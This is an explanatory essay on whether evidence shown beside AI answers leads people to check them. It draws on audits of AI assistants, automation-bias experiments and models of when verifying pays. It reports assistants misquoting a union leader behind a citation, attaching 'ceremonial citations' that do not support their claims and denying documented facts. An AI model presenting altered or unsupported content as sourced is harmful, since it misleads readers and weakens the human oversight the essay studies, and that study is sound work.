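# Does showing evidence beside AI claims make people check them?

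## What checking an AI claim involves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity often attach evidence to their answers, such as a numbered link, a quotation or the name of a report. Verifying, or checking, a claim means comparing it with evidence that does not depend on the system that made it. Reading a linked newspaper article counts as verification, but asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not, because the second answer comes from the same system. Researchers study how often people verify claims, how many errors they catch by doing so, and whether merely seeing evidence raises confidence in an answer that nobody has checked.

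In May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, a search assistant whose answers carry numbered links, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists in 18 countries grade such answers, and its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces this one. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that her members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The quote was followed by the number 4, which linked to a BBC article. In that article, Graham says her members can't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

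To discover this, a reader has to notice the small number and decide it is worth opening. She then has to find Graham's remark in the article and compare it with the quotation in the answer. The difference is easy to miss because the speaker, the meaning and the £8,000 all match, and someone skimming for the figure would find it and stop there. Finally, she has to act on the difference, for example by leaving the quotation out of whatever she is writing. The same answer also quoted a council spokesperson, with the number 6, but those words appear nowhere in the linked article. She would have to read the whole article to establish that.

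### The chance of catching an error

Each of these steps can fail, and a failure at any one of them lets the error through. The chance of catching an error is therefore a product:

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(open | notice) × P(find | open) × P(compare | find) × P(see | compare) × P(act | see)

The upright bar means "given", so P(open | notice) is the chance that a reader opens the source given that she has noticed it. The formula applies when the claim is wrong and the source would show that it is wrong. The numbers in the following example are invented.

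| Step | Chance, given the step before (invented) | Readers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the citation | 0.9 | 900 |
| Open the source | 0.2 | 180 |
| Find the relevant part | 0.7 | 126 |
| Compare it with the claim | 0.9 | 113 |
| See the mismatch | 0.8 | 91 |
| Act on it | 0.9 | 82 |

About 8% of readers catch the error, although those who open the source do fairly well at the later steps. Only 20% open it, so even if they did everything else perfectly, 80% of readers would still be left with the error. Because the chances at each step multiply, tripling the share who open the source would triple the share who catch the error, to nearly a quarter. Making sure that everyone who compares the claim with the source sees the mismatch would raise it only to about 10%.

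Averages like these can mislead. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some chatbot users fact-check regardless of the question and others never do, so an average rate of 0.2 wouldn't describe any particular user. People who open sources unprompted may also be more suspicious or better informed, and so better at spotting a mismatch than people whom an experimenter has told to look. It is therefore risky to multiply a click rate from one study by a detection rate from another.

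The formula also covers only one way of catching an error. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes a Toronto data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results, there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper headline about his death appeared just beneath the summary, and the analyst caught the contradiction without opening anything.

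A reader can check a claim perfectly against its cited source and still miss an error, because the source itself may be wrong. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited that victory. The claim matched its source, but both were false. Citation support, meaning whether the cited source backs the claim, therefore doesn't show that the claim is true, and to catch this kind of error the reader needs a second, unrelated source.

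### Forms of evidence

The forms that evidence takes differ mainly in how many of the steps they leave to the reader.

The barest form of evidence is a named authority. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives a made-up example: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The sentence sounds grounded, but the reader has to find the notice herself. Biswas and Lin searched 368,644 chatbot answers from two public collections of conversations and found that 31.9% invoked an outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. That gap is probably due in large part to what the collections preserve, since they show a web address in only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, which presents numbered links as standard. Individual cases still show the difference between naming a source and linking to it. An answer from Gemini to the Canadian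 broadcaster CBC cited what "CBC News reports highlight" about the Los Angeles fires, but none of the five links supplied led to CBC.

A link saves the reader from searching for the document, but not from the rest of the check. It often reveals little about the source, so the reader has to spend time and effort checking before learning whether the check was worth making. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual citation number "low-scent", drawing on information foraging, a theory that likens searchers to animals following a scent. A hover preview, the small box that appears when the pointer rests on a citation, adds some scent. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine assistants in July 2025 and found that all nine placed clickable references inside the text and seven showed something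 on hovering. A preview with a site's name and a page title helps a reader judge what sort of source it is, but the reader can't tell whether the page supports the claim unless the preview also contains the relevant lines.

A source passage is text from the source shown as evidence, so the reader doesn't have to open the source and find the text. The eight chatbot users whom Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred designs with excerpts for about this reason. But the system chooses the passage and may also write it. Graham's sentence in the Birmingham answer looked exactly like a source passage, including the quotation marks, and it was the part that was wrong. A passage is independent evidence only if software copies it unchanged or the reader can see it in its original place. For this reason, Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool has a button beside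 each excerpt that opens the source document at the highlighted lines.

Raw data are the unsummarised records, measurements or readings from which a claim follows. Google's AI Overview was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame and reported no record of his induction. It linked to the organisation's own list of 165 inductees, which included Ma. Anyone could have refuted the answer in a minute by reading the list. Medical scans and tables of trial results take more skill to interpret, which makes comparing and seeing the hard steps.

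More evidence does not always settle a question. The AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum and linked to three pages. The Star reports that the first page had no date, the second was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened in May 1986. Someone who read all three pages would have doubted the AI's answer but still not known the correct year.

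### Trust, reliance and who decides to check

Trust is an attitude, a person's stated or felt confidence in a system or an answer, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Researchers measure reliance by watching, for instance, whether people give the same answer as the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice and warn against using either trust or reliance as a stand-in for the other. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. People also rely on systems to save time and reduce their workload, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). And a reader can rate an answer with links as more trustworthy but make the same decision she would have made without them.

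Judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately requires knowing whether its output was right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. One explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. An experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows why measuring reliance must take the correctness of the output into account. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions beside a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. A participant who agreed with it every time would score three out of six. On the three questions the chatbot got right, her answers would match those of a careful participant who had checked its output, so only the other three could distinguish the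 two.

Checking is spontaneous when people do it without being told to, and assigned when the task or the experimenter requires it. Kambhamettu and colleagues studied assigned checking by giving 15 students and doctoral researchers ten minutes per task to review the evidence for a single claim, as if they were about to explain it to a colleague. Yazan and colleagues let participants choose whether to consult other sources. Ouyang and Narechania's user study falls in between, since they told 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers but did not mention the references.

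In the invented example, assigning the check sets the first two chances to 1, and the remaining four multiply to about 0.45. An experimenter who instructed those readers to open the source would report that 45% of them catch the error, while the same people left alone would catch it 8% of the time. Both figures would be correct, but it is less clear which applies to an overseer, a person responsible for judging an AI system's output before anyone accepts it or acts on it. The overseer is formally assigned to check, but if nobody verifies that she opens the sources, her checking may be close to spontaneous in practice.

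### Checkable claim or badge

On one view, visible evidence disciplines both the system and its readers by making claims checkable. The EBU holds that good sourcing lets users assess and verify what an assistant has used. Readers can test the claims that matter to them, and even if most never open a link, the few who do can expose an error for everyone else. The BBC, for example, had to open only one article to show that Perplexity had altered Graham's words. Without the link, it would have had to go through everything she had said about the strike. However, visible evidence disciplines the system only if developers respond when someone exposes their errors.

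The opposing view is that evidence raises trust without anyone reading it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU study, wrote of "ceremonial citations" that give an impression of thorough research but do not support the claims when someone checks. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three of them. One of the other six was a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

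Trusting a label that says AI-made material has been checked can be sensible. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which a human expert checked AI-made study materials, which were labelled accordingly. The label gave students an easy cue to rely on instead of checking the materials themselves, but the expert was a tutor they knew, who had done the work. The study also warns that such a label can remain in place after the checking has become cursory. When an AI attaches a citation to its own answer, no such tutor has checked it.

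The two views are compatible, since a link can help readers who open it and make those who don't more trusting. The dispute is over which effect is larger, and more invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 readers accept a certain wrong answer when it has no citation. With a citation, 82 catch the error. If the other 918 still accept the answer at a rate of 50%, 459 people end up wrong, so the citation has helped. If the citation raises their rate to 55%, 505 end up wrong, slightly more than without it. Where readers are assigned to check and 454 catch the error, acceptance among the rest would have to rise above 91% before the citation did harm. When checking is spontaneous, then, a fairly small increase in trust can determine whether a citation helps or harms, provided that the added trust carries over into decisions. When an answer is correct, the same rise in acceptance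 is a benefit, so much also depends on how often cited answers are wrong.

### What each kind of study can measure

Surveys record what people report about themselves. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verify answers some but not all of the time. That group could include both people who check once a month and people who check nearly everything, and their answers depend on memory and are influenced by a wish to seem careful. The interviews are better at showing what people take a source to mean, but eight people are too few to show how common a view is.

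Records of real use avoid the problem of self-report, but they have gaps. Click logs show when a user opens a source, but not what the user made of it. The chat records that Biswas and Lin analysed contain each user's next message but no clicks or browsing elsewhere, so a user who checked an answer in another window and then carried on counts as having accepted it. Most of what they label checking is a request to the chatbot itself, such as asking for its source, which may lead to verification but is not itself verification.

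Randomised experiments can establish that a citation causes a change, but their relevance depends on which change they measure. In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one sample conversation and asked for ratings on five-point scales, including how much they would trust the chatbot. This is good evidence about initial trust, but not about whether people would rely on the chatbot. Experiments that assign people to check claims test the later steps of the process. They can show that one display works better than another for people who are already checking, but not whether anyone would have checked without being asked. Audits, in which experts or software compare answers with their cited sources, don't study readers, but they do measure how much a perfect checker could find.

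The study by Yazan and colleagues captures more of the checking process than most studies do. Checking was optional, the chatbot's correctness varied at random, and a browser extension logged the pages participants visited, so the researchers could compare each person's checking with their final answer. The stakes were low, at £0.10 a question, and the log could not show whether participants found the relevant line on the pages they visited.

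## When checking is worth the effort

A reader who leaves a citation unopened isn't necessarily careless. Opening it takes time, the claim is probably right, and an error might not cost her much. A simple model of her choice compares what she can expect to gain from checking with what it costs. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the error if there is one, L is the loss from accepting the error, and c is the cost of checking. The term d covers everything that has to go right after she opens the source, from finding the relevant lines to acting on a mismatch.

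Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, that a check would reveal the error 60% of the time, and that accepting the error would cause a reader ten minutes of rework. Checking would save her an average of 18 seconds of rework (0.05 × 0.6 × 600 seconds). She should therefore check if the supporting passage appears beside the claim and takes 10 seconds to read, but not if she has to open a page and search it for 60 seconds. Opening the page would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above about 17%, or if the error would cause more than 33 minutes of rework.

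L is often smaller than it looks, because finding an error doesn't fix it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands a task to an AI and then decides how hard to check the result. Their formula has (b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w in place of the inequality's L, where b is her benefit from success, ℓ is her loss from failure, p_w is her chance of getting the task right when she redoes it, and C_w is the cost of redoing it. In this model, a worker who couldn't do the task herself gains nothing by catching the AI's mistake.

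The loss also depends on when she checks. An AI agent working through a long task can build on an early mistake and then have to start over. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for its user to confirm the work so far. Their 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with these pauses than when they confirmed only at the end, and 39 preferred the pauses.

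### Why people check reliable systems less

When a system improves, the chance of error, p, falls, and so does the gain from checking. The table shows this for the same reader, with the 10-second passage beside each claim.

| Chance of error | Expected gain from checking | Worth 10 seconds? | Errors accepted per 1,000 claims | Average cost to her per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 s | Yes | 20 | 22 s |
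| 3% | 10.8 s | Yes | 12 | 17.2 s |
| 2.5% | 9 s | No | 25 | 15 s |
| 1% | 3.6 s | No | 10 | 6 s |

Her own costs fall with each row of the table, so she is right to stop checking. But when the system's chance of error falls from 3% to 2.5%, she accepts twice as many errors. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information to gather when gathering it takes effort. In that model, AI advice can change how much a person finds out for herself in a way that makes her final decision worse, not counting the effort she saves.

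Each of those 25 errors counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging people this way. They imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and has advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge the strategy by whether the person could have expected the AI to do better than she would.

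A checking strategy that is sensible for the reader can be bad for whoever bears the loss. If an error wastes ten minutes of her time but an hour of her employer's, opening the 60-second source is worthwhile for the employer, whose expected gain is 108 seconds, but not for her. Huang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational worker with no automation bias can underperform in this way, and that a better AI can make her work worse for the institution. A slight difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other to pass it on unread.

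An employer could raise the worker's own stake, but it has to grow as errors get rarer. To make that 60-second check worthwhile, she must stand to lose 33 minutes when p is 5%, nearly three hours when it is 1%, and about 28 hours when it is 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. The example may understate the stake needed, because it holds d fixed. Human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, so d may fall along with p.

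### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Across five studies, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could see the mistake if they chose to trace the route.

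The first study varied the size of the maze. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, although the researchers had expected an effect at 25 by 25. Their explanation is that a small maze is about as easy to solve as to check, whereas in a large one the route saves a lot of work.

In the second study, some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no route. A third, exploratory study made checking easier by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong suggestion.

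In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate, but the extra pay had a smaller estimated effect than showing the highlighted route did in the same study (0.93 against 2.47, in the statistical model's units, not percentage points). In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their bonus to see the route as well as the suggestion. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for the route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

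These results fit the inequality well but test only part of it. The studies varied c, d and L but held p at 20%, far higher than many users would expect from a current chatbot. The blue line also left people little to check, so the absence of overreliance there doesn't show that anyone weighed the effort of checking against its benefits.

An earlier version of the experiment was closer to showing people a cited answer. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. Vasconcelos and colleagues saw no large effect and stopped early without reporting the figures. They suggest that people could skim five paragraphs almost as easily as one, so the highlighting saved them little effort. That is plausible, and some participants did describe skimming. But a null result can be explained this way whether the task was too easy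 or the explanation too hard, so researchers need to measure the effort each takes in advance.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Many explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that influenced it most. A person can find such a list reasonable without knowing whether the answer is right.

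Fok and Weld compiled 29 published results and noted whether each explanation allowed verification, and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. So close a match calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, already knowing the outcomes. One of the five successes is also the maze experiment, so the table doesn't independently support that experiment's finding.

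Mazes suit this kind of help because finding a route is slow and following one is quick. But if the route shown crosses a wall, people learn only that this route fails, and another may still exist. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that seeing a route to just one would help little, and that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

Two of their examples apply to citations. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the claim at a glance. But if an AI wrongly calls a film review positive, it can highlight the reviewer's genuine praise for the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Cited answers contain both kinds of claim. One passage can establish a birthplace or a date, but it can't establish that most studies agree or that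 a report was broadly favourable, because the contrary evidence may be in the part the AI left out. For such claims, showing a passage beside the answer makes c small without making d large.

Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand.

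### Judging a source before opening it

Readers have to decide whether to check a source before they know what they will find. In Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's theory of information foraging, people make such choices by following whatever cues they have about what a source contains, and they move on when the likely return no longer justifies the time. Checking can take more effort than readers expected because, as Kambhamettu and colleagues point out, the cited source may itself only cite another one.

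A good cue can make some checks worthwhile that otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose she spends one second looking at each source's page title, and one source in five seems wrong for its claim. Those claims have a 20% chance of error, against 1.25% for the rest, so the average is still 5%. Opening a suspicious source takes 60 seconds and saves an expected 72, and she can ignore the others. After subtracting the time spent looking at titles, she saves an average of 1.4 seconds per claim. That is not much, but without the titles no 60-second check was worth making. Titles wouldn't have helped with the altered quotation from Sharon Graham, though, because the link led to the right BBC article.

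### One reader or thirty

An error is more likely to be caught when many people read the same text. If 30 people read an article and each independently checks a given claim with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of them checks it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If d, the probability that a check catches an error, is 0.6, the chance that at least one reader catches it is 84%. A private chat has only one reader, so the chances are 10% and 6%.

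Checking a shared text is what economists call a public good, because one person does the work and everyone can benefit. If an error would cause each of the 30 readers to lose ten minutes, a check whose result reaches them all in time saves the group nine minutes on average. The person who checks gains only 18 seconds of that, and she may reasonably hope that someone else will do it. The 96% figure also depends on the readers deciding independently. If they all skip the same source because it is behind a paywall, having 30 readers doesn't make it more likely that someone will check it.

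The argument that a few diligent readers can protect everyone else applies to a newspaper article or a shared report. It doesn't apply to an answer that an AI wrote for one person, because nobody else reads it and could catch what that person misses.

### Where people depart from the calculation

People often describe their own checking in roughly these terms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they verify AI output selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide based on the consequences of an error; one, for example, checks again when the information is for a university essay. The 38% who said they always verify are harder to explain, unless they use AI only for things that matter or overstate how often they check.

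Conversation records also show differences between tasks. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. Conversations with unusually many such challenges were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because users can test a technical fix. But about 18% of the variation was between conversations even after adjustment for topic, model and length, and habit could explain much of that. Habit is to be expected, because calculating whether a check would gain 18 seconds would take longer than 18 seconds. The people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who always or never checked can't have been responding to p or L.

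Trust might also keep people from considering whether to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) interpret the philosopher Annette Baier as treating trust as "anti-monitoring": a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't supervise the repair. The inequality can represent trust only as a low estimate of p, so a trusting reader would still check if the stakes were high enough or the check easy enough. On Baier's view, the reader might not, because checking would mean she had stopped trusting. Ding and colleagues found that participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers and that checking was associated with lower trust ratings. Either view could explain this. Some of the citations were also random, so looking at them may have lowered trust.

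A trusting reader may have p wrong. If she believes it is 1% when it is 5%, she will skip the 10-second passage and lose 8 seconds a claim on average. She will also have trouble discovering her mistake, because an error she accepts looks like a correct answer unless it causes visible trouble. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats such misperception as central to whether a more capable AI leads to better joint work. Checking can help correct it, a benefit that the inequality leaves out, since even an occasional check teaches her something about how often the system errs.

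Programmers can misjudge p by a wide margin. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the other two. Half of the code that passed at first was therefore wrong, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If they had simply decided that a laboratory task wasn't worth much effort, they would probably have been less sure of their answers. Some also misjudged d, because they tested the code in ways that couldn't expose the defect.

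Attention seems to have mattered too. In interviews with 12 other AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that repeated success made people stop looking. One user said that a made-up article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. One success doesn't justify so large a drop, since it would only lower the failure rate a person has seen from, say, one in five tasks to one in six. Those 11 attempts came from just six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The exact rates could easily be off, but a failure seems to have put people on guard only for the next task.

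## Automation-bias experiments with correct instruments in view

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran experiments on cockpit automation in which participants had correct instruments and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They looked for omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which people follow the aid's wrong advice although better evidence is available. In the laboratory versions, the advice and the evidence were on the same screen, so participants could check the advice with little more than a glance.

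Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a constantly moving circle while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. If they didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

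Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six. The instructions warned that the aid could fail in both ways and said that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards, every student in this group recalled that the instruments had been accurate.

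Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students still did better with the aid overall. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it responded correctly 83 times and students without it 72 times. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better by 89 to 84. But the aid alone would have been right on 88, so students supervising it with perfect instruments barely improved on it. Aided students responded correctly to about 94% of events when the aid was right and 47% when it wasn't. At those rates, they would have done no better with an aid that failed on roughly a quarter of events than with no aid.

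Weighing the effort of checking against its benefit explains only part of this. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. They also didn't visibly gain from neglecting the gauges, since their joystick tracking was no better than the other group's and they found the session just as difficult. But they had little to lose, because they were taking part for course credit. Both kinds of error were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) likens this to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group, with the computer as the other member.

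### Failing to look, or looking and siding with the aid

A student who followed a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Making evidence more prominent should help only people who would otherwise not look at it.

Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios that showed everyone both readings. Seventy students imagined piloting an aircraft after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges changed. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station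 produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people commit commission errors mainly because they don't look at the instruments.

That is a reasonable conclusion, but besides removing the need to look, the scenarios had no joystick and no ten-second limit. Each question also gave the reliability of both sources as a percentage, and few people have such figures when they use a real system.

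Students in the scenarios also preferred to act. At the imaginary power station, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, so students leaned towards whichever source favoured a shutdown. The aid in the flight simulator also nearly always recommended an action, so some of the 65% may reflect a readiness to act rather than trust in machines.

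### Telling people to check

Another of Skitka's experiments tested remedies for automation bias. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, with the same kind of aid and the same accurate instruments. One group was told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and a second was told that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, and received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

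Students who were told only that they could verify made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those told that they had to verify made 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who were also taught about the errors made 2.59. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a detectable difference, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to work on. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

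This affects how to interpret the difference between assigned and spontaneous checking. The invented example of 1,000 readers assumed that everyone told to open the source would do so. Skitka's students had an explicit instruction, a reminder on the screen and the evidence in view, but many still followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

Making people aware of an AI system's errors may prompt more checking than making them responsible for the decision. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, recorded where participants clicked. In the first task, people made aware of system errors clicked an average of 22 times in a detailed view of the data, compared with 14.5 for people made responsible for the decision and 12 for the control group. However, the error-aware group spent less time in the main view during that task, so they may have shifted their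 checking to the detailed view rather than checked more overall. People also varied widely within each group of about 30, so the differences are suggestive at best.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

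Students responded better than professional pilots to being held accountable. In a further experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may have added less for them. What people have to answer for also seems to matter. For example, a reviewer whose manager counts finished documents is accountable for output rather than accuracy.

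### Pilots who remembered evidence that wasn't there

The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alert system showed a false message that an engine was on fire. Beforehand, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

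Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that pilots in these studies "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although those indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see.

A pilot with such a memory would sincerely report having verified the alarm. Similarly, some people who say they always verify AI output may be describing checks they never made. This is a more serious problem for surveys than exaggeration, because asking people to be honest wouldn't correct their answers. An overseer's own memory of comparing a claim with its source also can't establish that she did so.

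### Attention and the effort of verifying

In a widely cited 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such errors chiefly in terms of attention. They argued that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. Work by Mosier and others on pilots under time pressure fits this account. Pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis and double-checked more when their indicators conflicted, but they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate when they also had to hurry.

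But workload can't be the whole explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of errors in prescriptions. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on clinically wrong alerts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed the number of these mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that people show automation bias even when they have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the output also contributes.

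The effort of correcting an error may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This fits Huang and colleagues' model, in which the effort of redoing a task reduces the gain from checking it. An interface can therefore discourage checking even when the evidence is easy to read, for instance if users can accept a claim with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

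### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 trained pathology experts using a real AI model. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

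Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with the AI's estimate. Half the judgements in each round had a time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from collections it had not trained on. The experts could see the image throughout and zoom in, but checking the AI's estimate properly would have meant counting cells, which is too slow for routine work.

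Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI. But in about 7% of the aided judgements, an expert who had first placed the sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues note that other medical studies have found rates of 6% to 11%.

The experts' 7% and the students' 65% measure different things. Skitka counted errors as a share of the occasions when the aid was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues counted them as a share of all aided judgements, including those where the AI was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for one judgement in five, and that the experts had been right alone on 85% of those. Only 17% of all judgements would then have given an expert the chance to make this error, and a 7% rate would mean that experts switched to the wrong answer in about four in ten of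 those cases. The 7% may also overstate the AI's influence, because nobody judged the images twice without the AI, and some experts would probably have changed their minds anyway, particularly on samples close to 25%.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates further from the truth. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the influence of a number on the judgement of someone who has seen it. This influence alone isn't evidence of a mistake because, as they acknowledge, giving independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight is generally rational. The average weight also doesn't show whether experts gave the AI less weight on the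 images it misjudged, which is the important question.

### Whether unmotivated participants explain the effect

Many experiments on AI advice recruit online crowd workers, who earn small sums for tasks they have no other reason to care about. It is reasonable to object that such people would accept almost any suggestion to finish sooner, and the same objection applies to the students in Skitka's experiments. The maze experiments give it some support, since participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more.

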